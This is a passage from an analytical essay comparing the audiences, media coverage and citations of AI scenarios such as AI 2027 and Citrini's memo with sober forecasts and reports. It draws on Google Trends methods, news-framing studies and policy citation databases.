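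Such a count would leave out Chinese-language coverage of *AI 2027*. A search of news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs, mostly covering 4 to 7 April 2025, found nine items. One, an article, appeared first on WeChat and then on the financial site Sina Finance and the news site The Paper, all within about a day of the scenario's release. Its headline described a "doomsday timeline" in which superintelligence takes over the world in 2027, but did not contain the title "AI 2027", so even a search of Chinese headlines for the title would miss it.

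A thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had 155,480 views and more than 36 replies. The Dwarkesh Patel interview had a similar figure, 166,000, although the units differ. The only other items with public view counts were two Bilibili videos, with 105 and 844 views, and a blog post with 24, so the thread accounted for more than 99% of the recorded views. These numbers are a minimum for Chinese interest in the scenario, because the search covered only the first few days and there are no public figures for Sina Finance or The Paper, which both have large audiences.

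Much of this audience saw an altered version of the story. In the original, the plot centers on a race between the United States and China, and Chinese spies steal an American AI system. The article on Sina Finance and The Paper removed everything about China from the timeline. Several of the other items did much the same, probably to avoid trouble with censors. On Zhihu, many people complained that the scenario was hostile to China. A count of mentions would include all of these as coverage of *AI 2027*.

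Several items gave the report's length as 76 pages, but it has 71, which suggests that some of the writers copied from each other. Nine mentions may therefore represent fewer than nine people who opened the original.

### February 2026

The International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, Shumer's essay on 10 February and Citrini's memo on 22 February. Because the dates are so close, public interest in AI was roughly the same when each appeared, so February 2026 is the best available month for comparing them. No published search, page-view or article counts seem to cover all three works. The queries below would produce these counts.

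| Work | Query in Google Trends | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | "International AI Safety Report" + "AI safety report" | Other reports on AI safety; the 2025 edition |
| Shumer's essay | "Matt Shumer" + "something big is happening" | Ordinary uses of the phrase; interest in Shumer's company |
| Citrini's memo | Citrini + "global intelligence crisis" | The firm's other research |

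The plus sign means "or". The researcher should put all three queries on one worldwide graph for January to March 2026, then repeat it for the United States. If the Safety Report shows as zero, the researcher can use a fourth term of middling popularity to compare it with Citrini. Suppose the fourth term peaks at 5 on a graph with Citrini, and the report peaks at 4 on a graph with the fourth term. The report's peak is then 4% of the fourth term's peak, or 0.2 on Citrini's scale. Rounding makes this figure rough, but it is more informative than zero.

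Google (2025) announced a new interface for programmers that uses the same scale for every request, so a researcher could download data for each term separately and compare them directly. The data go back about five years, far enough to include every work discussed here. They still show relative search interest rather than the number of searches, and only testers whom Google selects can use the interface.

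The researcher should count the news articles that mention each work in the 14 days from its release, using the same Media Cloud list for all three. Articles with the title or author in the headline need a separate count because they are more likely to be about the work. The Safety Report may need a longer window. According to its press release, the findings would inform a summit in India later that month, and some journalists probably waited until then to mention it.

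In the first week after Citrini's memo was published, 11 outlets ran at least 17 articles about it. These articles are neither a complete nor a random sample of the coverage. Eight ran in business, finance or stock-market sections, including those of the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Economist. Three ran in the technology sections of the Guardian, the South China Morning Post and India's Economic Times. Two ran in general international news, and four had no clear section. In addition to these 17, Bloomberg covered the memo as a Wall Street story and called it a "self-published work of fiction".

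Judging by their headlines, four of these 17 articles were mainly about who wrote the memo and five were about critics or investors who dismissed it, so fewer than half were mainly about its predictions. A fall in share prices on the first trading day gave business desks a reason to run the first article, and each new reaction gave editors a reason to run another. A mention count includes all of these articles, so a work that experts attack can easily get a higher count than one they accept.

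Much of the criticism concerned basic economics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, reported that Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times thought Citrini's scenario broke the rules of national accounting, because if AI produces enormous output, someone has to be buying it or investing in it. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly objected that AI companies can't earn billions from a huge supply of goods unless most people can afford them. Readers of these articles saw Citrini's plot alongside a reason to doubt it.

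New York magazine and business journalists covered Shumer's essay. Lichtenberg, Fortune's business editor, later described Citrini's memo as similar to it in reach and tone. Fortune had itself published Shumer's essay, one of the main texts in the debate it was covering, so a count of "mentions" would include both the essay and Fortune's articles about it.

The Safety Report's press release on PR Newswire listed AI's gold-medal performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad, its weekly users (at least 700 million), deepfakes, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the weaknesses of safeguards. Different news desks cover these subjects, and an article about deepfakes could use one of the report's findings without giving its title, so a search for the title would miss the article. Citrini's memo had one plot and one alarming set of numbers, and almost any article that used them would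 also name Citrini.

The memo also had somewhat better timing. According to Lichtenberg, new capabilities in Anthropic's Claude had helped cut about $2 trillion from the value of software companies a few weeks earlier, and financial journalists were already writing about AI's threat to business when Citrini published the memo. If the Safety Report had come out on 22 February and the memo on 3 February, the gap in coverage might have been smaller, but the report probably wouldn't have become a stock-market story.

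### How much AI news is about speculative risk

Existential risk is uncommon in news coverage of AI, even among articles that report harms or risks. In a study of 27 countries, Allaham and colleagues found 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm or risk from AI. Of these, 7.24% mentioned existential risk, which in this study included human extinction, loss of control and AI systems acting against human interests. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9%.

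Those percentages leave out articles that reported no harm. The team retrieved 42,853 articles about AI, and roughly 1,180 of them, under 3%, mentioned existential risk. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the harms into categories and made some mistakes, but the researchers kept only categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples that human readers identified. If it missed 30% of the articles that mentioned existential risk and wrongly included none, the true share would be about 10% of articles on harms, still far below the share for societal risks.

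Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). Outlets in Europe and the Middle East mentioned it most often, at 9.0%, and those in Africa least often.

The six-country study used broader categories. About 20% of American articles on AI's harms covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations", one of the highest shares among the six countries. That category also includes ordinary failures, so 20% is not the share on extinction. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about weak guardrails on chatbots, while right-leaning ones wrote more about catastrophe and loss of control. The most common category in each country was either socioeconomic and environmental harm or malicious use.

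The trend gives some support to the idea that coverage has become more dramatic. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the six months after, using software that labels the type of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other labels. The number of articles rose a little over sixfold, from 132 a month to 842, although the paper's abstract reports a tenfold increase.

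Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences from before the launch and 64% of those from after it. The other reader's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats from AI rose from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. The researchers attribute much of the overall shift towards AI as a source of danger to specific problems such as fraud and abuse.

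These studies classify articles by subject, but scenarios and forecasts differ in form. An article about Citrini's memo would count as coverage of economic risk, along with articles about actual layoffs and surveys of employers. Economic risks appeared in about a quarter of the articles on harms in the 27-country study, and nobody knows how many of those articles described imagined futures. The low figure for existential risk is good evidence that extinction does not dominate AI news, but weaker evidence about how common dramatic stories are in general.

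The data are also old. The newest articles in any of these studies date from October 2024, six months before *AI 2027* was published, and existential risk's share of news coverage could be considerably higher now.

Opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers have argued about AI's short-term risks more often than its long-term risks, even though opinion writers don't need an event to report. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the papers' opinion sections from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Three academics read them and classed 31 as arguments about short-term risk, meaning concrete present problems, and 11 as arguments about long-term risk, meaning hypothetical or existential threats. The other 32 made no central argument about risk.

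After ChatGPT's release, short-term arguments increased much more than long-term ones. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the long-term pieces, so even the figure of 11 depends heavily on that person. None of the computer scientists wrote a long-term piece.

None of the 11 pieces on long-term risk came from a politician. Three of the politicians' pieces dealt with short-term risk and nine with no risk at all. Bruinsma and colleagues give the politicians' total as 14 rather than 12, so two pieces may be in the wrong column. A Swedish politician who followed the debate in these newspapers could have read about existential risk, mostly from academics, but the politicians who wrote about AI chose other subjects.

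## Citations in research and policy documents

The expert survey, the AI Index and the Safety Report have probably been cited far more than Shumer's essay and Citrini's memo, although the essay and memo have had more views. *AI 2027* is harder to place because it is a website, and citation databases mostly count works with a scholarly record. Nobody seems to have published citation counts for all of these works on one date, so this order is based on indirect evidence, such as the reference lists of policy documents. Some of those documents also use Epoch AI's figures, so its work reaches people who never visit its site.

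### How the databases find citations

Google Scholar is the broadest of the three main tools. Its software crawls the web for scholarly writing, including preprints, theses and some reports, and extracts the references. It can also create a bare entry for a work that it finds only in other papers' references, so *AI 2027* can collect citations there. But writers cite websites in different ways. Some will list *AI 2027* under its five authors' names, others will credit the AI Futures Project, and others will only put a link in a footnote. Google Scholar may spread these citations over several entries or miss them.

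The company Altmetric tracks mentions of research in news articles, blogs, social media, Wikipedia and policy documents. It recognises a work mainly by its DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles. A work without a DOI or similar identifier usually has no Altmetric record, so its score is missing rather than zero.

The Altmetric score is a weighted sum of these mentions. By default, a news article has long been worth 8 points and a policy document 3, while a post on X is worth a fraction of a point. The score measures how much attention a paper attracted, not its accuracy or quality. A paper that three newspapers ridiculed would get about 24 points, more than the 21 for one that seven government bodies relied on.

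Policy citations are rare for research of any kind, so it is normal for an AI paper to have none. Murat describes a 2017 study of nearly 11.3 million papers published between 2000 and 2014 in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*. Altmetric had found a policy citation for only 0.32% of them, or about 36,000.

Overton is a database of documents written mainly by or for policymakers, including reports by think tanks and international organisations. It tracks over 21 million of them, according to the University of Hull's *Overton Index*. Many have no bibliography, so the software has to look for references in the text. Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* explains that the software splits a document into chunks, usually paragraphs, and checks each one for signs of a reference, such as italics, author names, journal titles or "et al."

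Staff at the United Nations University (UNU) searched Overton in several ways to find out who used their research. One search used each paper's DOI to find documents that cited it. Another was a text search for the names of the university's institutes, which also found documents without a formal citation. Only a text search is likely to find mentions of *AI 2027*, but it would also return documents about AI budgets for 2027. The title causes the same problem in Google Trends.

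Overton detects no citations in most of the policy documents in its database. In June 2025, 7.7% of the documents contained a scholarly reference and 10.6% contained a reference to another policy document. Government documents are the least likely to cite scholarship, according to Overton. On average, think tanks' documents contain very roughly twice as many scholarly references as government documents, and intergovernmental organisations' documents contain many times more. A work with many citations in Overton may therefore be popular with UN agencies and the OECD but almost unknown in ministries.

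The number of organisations that cite a work depends partly on how governments host their documents. Overton treats each Australian department as a separate source because each hosts its own documents, so the same amount of use would look more widespread in Australia than in a country that puts everything on one government website.

### What the counts would have to combine

Google Scholar shows a running citation count for each entry, but a fair comparison requires merging the entries for each work and reading all the counts on the same day. The publishers' own figures don't help much because they measure different things.

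| Work | What a count has to combine | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The website, the PDF and five supplements | None known for the scenario |
| Survey by Grace and colleagues | The preprint and the journal article | None known |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Two editions and the updates between them | None known |
| AI Index | Nine editions since 2017 | "Hundreds of academic citations" for earlier editions, on Stanford HAI's page for the 2026 edition |
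| Epoch AI | Papers, web articles and databases | 6,700 domains linking to its site, as of January 2026 |

At least one research database seems to leave out *AI 2027*. Rankless's profile of Eli Lifland, based on the open research catalogue OpenAlex, lists four papers and 279 citations. At least three of the papers are about making machine-learning systems harder to fool, so the 279 citations probably don't include any to *AI 2027*, by far his best-known work.

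Much of Epoch AI's work has the same disadvantage, because Epoch publishes many of its findings as web articles and interactive databases. Citation databases favour journal articles and preprints, which some forecasters write but scenario writers mostly don't.

Grace and colleagues have the best scholarly record of the five, with a preprint and an article in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. The preprint came out more than a year before *AI 2027*, so a fair comparison would count only citations since April 2025. Stanford HAI reports "hundreds" of citations for the AI Index. Even 900 would average about 112 for each of the eight earlier editions.

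Inbound links would be a better measure for websites than academic citations. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) reports links from 6,700 domains, four times as many as in 2024. A count for ai-2027.com from the same tool would let readers compare the scenario directly with Epoch, although a link from a hobbyist's blog would count as much as one from a ministry.

Shumer's essay and Citrini's memo almost certainly rank lower by citations than by views. Both are less than a year old, neither is a scholarly work, and researchers who study AI and jobs have better evidence to cite. *AI 2027* could still have a respectable number of citations on Google Scholar, because AI researchers discuss it widely and often cite web pages. It is unclear whether it has more citations than the survey.

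### A reference list from RAND

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was written mainly for American policymakers. They note that most of the forecasting literature is on blogs, forums, prediction platforms and research organisations' websites. Only three of the 34 works in the reference list of their own first chapter are articles in academic journals.

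One of those three is the survey by Grace and colleagues. The list also includes an Epoch AI article on the growth of computing power, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and the Safety Report. It does not include *AI 2027*, although RAND's team thanks Kokotajlo for feedback. The summary, the part a busy official is most likely to read, has its own reference list, and the survey is the only work in it.

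This is weak evidence about the scenario, because an introductory chapter is not the most natural place to cite a scenario. It is better evidence that citation counts can split a single work into several. The list has three entries for the Safety Report: the first edition from January 2025, an update from that October and the second edition from February 2026. A database would credit each entry with one citation, while a person listing the reports RAND had used would probably count all three as one.

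### How research reaches officials through think tanks

Think tanks are the main route by which scientific evidence gets into American government documents, according to *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, a Northwestern University working paper by Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026). They took more than 1.8 million American policy documents from the Overton database, published between January 1998 and September 2021 by 231 think tanks and 105 federal, state and city government organisations. They then used DOIs to match the scientific references to a catalogue of publications, and matched about 94% of the DOIs.

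A document counted as science-based if it cited at least one scientific publication, which is a low bar. Government organisations cited 81,163 policy documents, of which 32,219 (about 40%) were science-based. Think tanks produced more of these science-based documents than other government bodies or intergovernmental organisations did. In the remaining 60%, government organisations mostly cited each other. This contrast was especially strong in Congress.

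Congressional committees in both chambers were also more likely to cite left-leaning think tanks when Democrats were in control and right-leaning ones when Republicans were. The researchers found this by analysing 33,336 documents from House committees and 15,816 from Senate committees, adjusting for subject and year.

Think tanks also cited each other along partisan lines. Among 51,704 of these citations, left-leaning institutions cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones. Right-leaning institutions cited one another more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. The preference was weaker when both documents cited science, and weakest when that science was highly cited. It weakened mostly because partisan think tanks cited non-ideological ones such as RAND, rather than the other side.

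If AI policy follows the same pattern, an official is more likely to read about the survey of AI researchers in a report like RAND's than to read the survey itself. Some comments from Epoch AI's users fit this pattern. Markus Anderljung, policy director at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said Epoch AI was among the organisations he cited most often, and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said it was probably the one he cited most. Epoch AI selected these comments for a report that also asks for donations, so they don't show how typical such users are.

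The working paper cannot show whether policymakers prefer forecasts to scenarios. Its data end more than a year before the launch of ChatGPT, so of the works compared here, only early editions of the AI Index are old enough to appear. Its definition of science also doesn't distinguish between forecasts and scenarios. A think-tank report that cited only *AI 2027* or only Epoch AI's web charts would not count as science-based. The researchers recorded citations but not how the citing documents interpreted the cited work. They also can't tell whether citing science makes think tanks less partisan or whether think tanks cite more science on less partisan subjects.

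### Epoch AI's figures at second hand

Epoch AI's data reach the readers of several other publications. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note on the US Federal Reserve's website, puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at an estimated 74%, China's at 14% and the EU's at 4.8%. The sentence with these numbers does not mention Epoch AI, which is listed among the sources under the chart, so a reader could remember the 74% as a Federal Reserve figure.

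The most important caveat, also under the chart, is that the data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, whereas the main text presents 74% as the American share of the global total. The percentages may still be about right if the missing machines are spread across countries like the known ones, but Haag warns in an appendix that figures for China's high-end computing are unreliable.

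The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, used Epoch AI's data in the first chart of its report *Energy and AI* (2025). The chart shows that the computing power used to train leading AI models had grown about 350,000-fold since 2014. The report credits "EpochAI", without a space, so a text search for "Epoch AI" could miss it. A search for scholarly references would probably miss Haag's source line, which has no title, author or DOI. An automatic count could easily leave out these two citations, which are among the most prestigious that Epoch AI lists.

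Epoch AI's credit can disappear when others reuse the chart. The IEA also offers the chart separately on its website, as *Notable AI model training compute, 2014-2024* (2025), with a suggested citation that names only the IEA. An official who copied the chart into a briefing and used that citation would be citing the IEA correctly, but readers would see no sign that Epoch AI had supplied data.

*AI 2027* also relies on Epoch AI. Romeo Dean, one of its authors, expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow about tenfold by the end of 2027 (*Compute Forecast*, Dean 2025). He assumed that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year, a rate he took from Epoch AI, and that chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year, his own estimate. Over three years, these trends multiply computing power by about 2.5 and 4.5 respectively, or slightly more than tenfold together. Dean also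 checked his figures for the chips that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta owned against Epoch AI's ranges.

The team used most of this forecast directly in the story, so Epoch AI's research helped shape what everyone reads about the fictional company's giant data centres. Far fewer people learn where the number came from. If 1% of the scenario's first million visitors opened the computing supplement, that would be about 10,000 people, roughly as many as subscribed to Epoch AI's newsletter at the start of 2026.

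Epoch AI's work also reaches readers through the AI Index, which commissioned short data analyses from it in 2025. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford HAI told Epoch AI that his colleagues on the index used Epoch AI's material extensively. A government document that cites only the AI Index may therefore contain Epoch AI's work, and one that cites both may have fewer independent sources than it seems to.

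Philip Fox, who worked on both the Safety Report and *Europe 2031*, said that he and his colleagues relied heavily on Epoch AI's database of computing clusters for a report on Germany's AI computing strategy. He said that their report informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

Nobody can calculate a total audience from these examples, because the Federal Reserve and the IEA don't appear to publish readership figures for these two documents, and the same official might see Epoch AI's data in both. The examples do show that Epoch AI's website traffic understates how many people encounter its findings. Website traffic also understates the audience of *AI 2027*, but people who retold its plot usually named the scenario.

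### From citing to reading

A citation is evidence that a writer knew of a work and used it, perhaps for only one number. For example, the IEA's chart of training computing power appears in an introductory chapter to illustrate how fast AI has grown, before the report turns to electricity demand. An analyst had to understand one dataset to make the chart, but didn't need to read Epoch AI's forecasts.

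Some citations are critical. Haag lists Stanford's ranking of countries by AI strength alongside three similar indices, then warns that the way they weight and combine indicators can hide what matters. He also compares a survey from Stanford and McKinsey, in which 82% of North American organisations used AI, with an official figure of 9.4% for American firms. He attributes such gaps largely to how many big companies private surveys include. A database would count these as ordinary citations of Stanford's work, without recording his reservations.

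News citations of the expert survey have mostly been about a few striking results. AI Impacts (2016), the research group behind the survey, keeps a list of publications that cite its work, last updated in January 2024. Of the first five articles listed for the survey, two have headlines about a 5% chance of human extinction and one has a headline about a 50% chance that AI will beat humans at every task within 20 years. None of the five headlines mentions 2116, the survey's much later date for automating every occupation.

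Writers can also cite a source they haven't read by copying the reference from another writer or, now, by using AI. Large language models wrote most of the first draft of RAND's report. Sarma and colleagues found that the models sometimes gave wrong publication years, misattributed quotations or cited papers that did not exist. Each of the four co-authors then checked every reference. This makes the final list more trustworthy than many, but checking that a paper exists and supports a claim is much less than reading it. Organisations that check less carefully will publish citations that no human has looked at, and these will probably favour works that appeared often in the models' training data.

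Officials can also read a great deal without citing it. More than nine in ten of Overton's documents contain no recognised scholarly reference, and the database can't include emails, private briefings or conversations. Abigail Olvera, research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, told Epoch AI that she had heard people in Washington's federal policy circles say they liked something it had written. If those people never cite it in a public document, these counts won't include their reading.

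## Does the gap survive a like-for-like comparison?

The gap shrinks in a like-for-like comparison but probably doesn't disappear. *AI 2027* and Citrini's memo seem to have had larger audiences than the sober works closest to them in date and subject. But other scenarios, including a later one by nearly the same team, show no sign of comparable audiences. A few figures from sober reports have also probably spread as widely as any scenario.

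### Famous scenarios and average reports

One objection to the comparisons so far is that they set famous scenarios against average reports. *AI 2027*, Shumer's essay and Citrini's memo are on the list because they went viral, while the official reports are on it because of who published them.

This matters because most publications get very little attention and a few get an enormous amount. Suppose there are ten scenarios and ten reports. In each group, nine works have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 5,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 readers. The tenth report has 12,000 readers and the tenth scenario has a million.

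| | Scenarios | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Median audience | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Mean audience | 104,400 | 5,600 |
| Largest audience | 1,000,000 | 12,000 |

The scenarios' mean audience is almost 19 times that of the reports, and their largest audience is 83 times as large. One successful scenario accounts for the entire difference, and the typical scenario reaches no more people than the typical report.

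The group with more works has more chances of a viral hit. Suppose every work has a 1% chance of going viral, whatever its form. Fifty scenarios then have about a 40% chance of producing at least one viral hit, and ten reports have about a 10% chance.

Equal medians don't prove that form is irrelevant, though. If telling a story raised the chance of reaching a million readers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the median would hardly move, but an author who wanted a large audience would have a good reason to write a story. Measuring such small chances requires a large sample. To be 95% confident that a report's chance was below 1%, a researcher would need about 300 reports, none of which had reached a million readers. No list that large seems to exist for AI forecasts or AI scenarios, so matched pairs are the best available check.

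### Two works from April 2025

Twelve days after *AI 2027* came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" with Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They also expect that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means.

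The two works came out in the same month, cover the same subject, and are both long and free to read. Both also had authors with a following. Alexander writes a popular blog, and Narayanan and Kapoor had a newsletter and a book, both called *AI Snake Oil*.

The two pieces also differ in many other ways. *AI 2027* is an alarming story on its own specially designed website, while "AI as Normal Technology" is a calm argument on an institute's web page. The *AI 2027* team also promoted their work hard. Besides the interviews with Hard Fork and Glenn Beck, Kokotajlo and colleagues list appearances on Lawfare and several other podcasts, talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, and an open offer to bet against sceptics.

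"AI as Normal Technology" seems to have no public visitor count. *AI 2027* very likely had more visitors in its first weeks, since it had almost a million and few essays on any subject attract that many. But Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote that "AI as Normal Technology" had become the most influential thing either of them had done, and they renamed their newsletter after it. In May 2025 the New Yorker ran an article by Joshua Rothman that compared the two works as rival views of the future. The gap in reach between them is probably far smaller than the gap between *AI 2027* and a typical UN report.

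Their audiences aren't independent, however. Journalists who wanted a contrast to *AI 2027* could cite "AI as Normal Technology", and the scenario's team also drew attention to it. Two of the 17 posts in the AI Futures Project's *Sitemap* for 2025 are about the essay: "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology" and "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor probably gained some readers because their essay became the standard alternative to a famous scenario, and a similar essay without a famous rival might have had far fewer.

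### The same team's second scenario

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the best test of whether the format was enough to attract a large audience. It shares four of *AI 2027*'s five authors, and both works are dated stories with supplements, each published on a dedicated website.

*AI 2040* even had some advantages. Its team was already well known and had spent most of their time on it for a year. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the team had given it an early look. A comment on the AI Futures Project announcement says that staff at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, also worked on *AI 2040* for many months.

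*AI 2040* got less early attention, as far as public records show. Those records include no announcement of a million visitors, but this is weak evidence because the team may not have published a figure. The launch post on the AI Futures Project blog had 200 likes and 53 comments. These counts are a poor measure of public attention, but they can be compared with those for the team's quantitative forecasting work, which went to the same subscribers. A December 2025 post about an update to the team's forecasting model had 170 likes and 49 comments.

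The story's lead on the blog was therefore small. Its real lead could be larger, since some people who enjoyed the story may have gone to its website and not returned to like the post. Likes also varied a lot among the sober posts. A clarification of how the team's forecasts had changed had 48, and an invitation to forecast AI progress in 2026 had 30. These two posts were at most a few weeks old when the likes were counted, but the sixfold range still suggests that a post's form matters less than its subject.

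Several differences could explain why *AI 2040* spread less. It recommends a policy and ends well, whereas in one ending of *AI 2027* almost everyone dies. The date in its title was 14 years away at publication, compared with two for *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander wrote that he had contributed less text to *AI 2040* than to *AI 2027*, and the team did not list him as a co-author, partly so that he could discuss it more freely. *AI 2040* was also a sequel, so its format was no longer new. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered, but the comparison suggests that a detailed, dated story by well-known forecasters isn't enough to draw a huge audience.

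### Citrini's memo and the reply from Citadel Securities

Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied to Citrini within days, and Lichtenberg (2026) summarised his reply in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight cited data from the jobs site Indeed showing that openings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and a survey that found stable daily use of generative AI at work. He also argued that rapid automation would limit itself, because replacing office workers would take far more computing power, the extra demand would raise the price of computing, and employers would stop replacing people wherever the machine cost more than the worker.

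The memo and the reply came out in the same week, covered the same subject and were written for investors. Citadel Securities is a much larger and better-known firm, which favours the reply, but Citrini probably had better distribution. Lichtenberg writes that Citrini's newsletter had become the top finance publication on Substack after it spotted early investments in AI and weight-loss drugs. It therefore had many subscribers who could pass the memo on.

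Citadel's reply has no public view count to compare with the 19 million views of Citrini's launch post. News coverage isn't a fair comparison either, because journalists can cover the memo alone but can hardly cover the reply without mentioning the memo, so each article about the reply gave the memo more publicity. Lichtenberg, for example, retells Citrini's plot, with its mortgage defaults and failing software companies, before he gets to Flight's objections. A better match would be a sober forecast of AI's effect on jobs that was published that month but not written in response to the memo.

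Fortune could make a cleaner comparison with its own web traffic. In the same month, its site published a version of Shumer's essay and a reply by Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, two policy specialists who called his tone irresponsible. Like Shumer, Chilson and Frazier use personal stories, such as one about a father who researched his son's illness with Google's Gemini. A large difference in readers would therefore point to alarm, or to Shumer's sudden fame, rather than to storytelling.

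### Scenarios with small audiences

Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote another year-by-year scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he posted on LessWrong in August 2021. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds it remarkably similar to the real 2026. Accuracy evidently did not bring it a mass audience, and for years it was known mainly to people who already followed AI forecasting. It had the same lead author as *AI 2027* but no celebrated co-writer, dedicated website or press campaign, and it came out more than a year before ChatGPT.

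*AI 2027* prompted other scenarios. In one, "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline" by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the rapid improvement of AI into the 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that they had left all these shocks out of their story because each was less likely than not, even though at least one would probably happen. For example, if each had an independent 30% chance, the chance of at least one would be 66%. There is no sign that Yitzi's version reached more than a small fraction of the original's audience.

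The five stories in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* are also close to *AI 2027* in form. They have dates, invented companies called FrontierAI and OmniAI, and two endings each. In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data. In one ending, "A bright winter", investors flee, but ordinary people keep using cheap, helpful AI. In the other, "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model, and hackers use uncensored versions of it to cripple businesses and local governments. The Centre wrote these stories for policymakers, so a small public audience wouldn't mean they had failed.

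The Centre's website could also provide an unusually fair test of whether alarming endings attract more readers, because "Decentralised mayhem" and "A bright winter" have the same authors, design, publication date and opening chapters. Readers choose a scenario and an ending by clicking on cards, so the site's analytics may show which of the two more people open. The Centre does not seem to have published these figures.

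A fair sample of scenarios has to include ones that few people read. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to *AI 2027*. If they kept a list of entries, a researcher could follow all of them, not just the winners, and see how many found an audience. The entries would all be responses to *AI 2027*, but the researcher would not have picked them for their success.

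### Sober numbers that spread widely

Some sober findings have spread very widely, usually as a single number or chart. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a chart showing the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The task length that models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. The chart became one of the best known in AI, and people shared new versions as new models came out.

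METR's website had a much smaller audience than that suggests. Similarweb estimates that it had 188,200 visits in October 2025, less than half as many as Epoch AI's. Most people probably saw the chart in a post, article or talk. They often missed that its task lengths were for a 50% success rate. At 80%, the tasks were only about a fifth as long. The chart measures how long the tasks take humans, but some people thought it showed how long a model could work unattended.

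*AI 2027* used the same trend to forecast when AI would outperform human programmers. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they added this simple extrapolation late, as an easier alternative to a more detailed method that had influenced their views more. Critics focused on the simple version, and one complained that under its assumptions even "a sloth with an abacus" would soon lead to human-level AI.

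The best-known statistic about automation dates from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a program to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, and counted those above 70% as high risk. Their paper has more than ten thousand academic citations, and journalists have quoted the 47% figure for over a decade.

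Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might be technically able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not try to predict how many jobs employers would automate, though many people took the result as a prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear. The result also depends on treating each occupation as a unit. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers do and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

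In March 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, wrote that generative AI could expose the *equivalent* of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. As the figure spread, it lost the word "equivalent", which matters because a third of the work in each of three jobs would count as one full-time job, even if all three workers stayed employed. Briggs and Kodnani expected AI to assist most of the affected workers rather than replace them. They also estimated that it could raise the world's yearly output by 7% over ten years, but many headlines led with the jobs. Both estimates came from the same authors on the same day, so the headlines are some evidence that the threat attracted more attention than the benefit.

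### What the extinction figure left out

People who repeated the extinction-risk figure from the surveys of AI researchers left out more than a word. In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that half of more than 700 researchers had given AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. They compared this to boarding a plane after half of its engineers had said there was a 10% chance of a crash.

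The 2022 survey they cited had 738 respondents, but different people got different questions, and only 162 answered the one behind the claim. That question was about extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by humans' inability to control AI. About one in six of the researchers contacted took part. Those who did were experts in building AI, which doesn't necessarily make them good at forecasting its effects on humanity.

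The larger survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 shows how much the wording matters. The median estimate was 5% when they asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, but 10% when they asked only about those outcomes resulting from an inability to control advanced AI. The second case is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily gave inconsistent answers, but a difference this large suggests that many of the answers were rough guesses.

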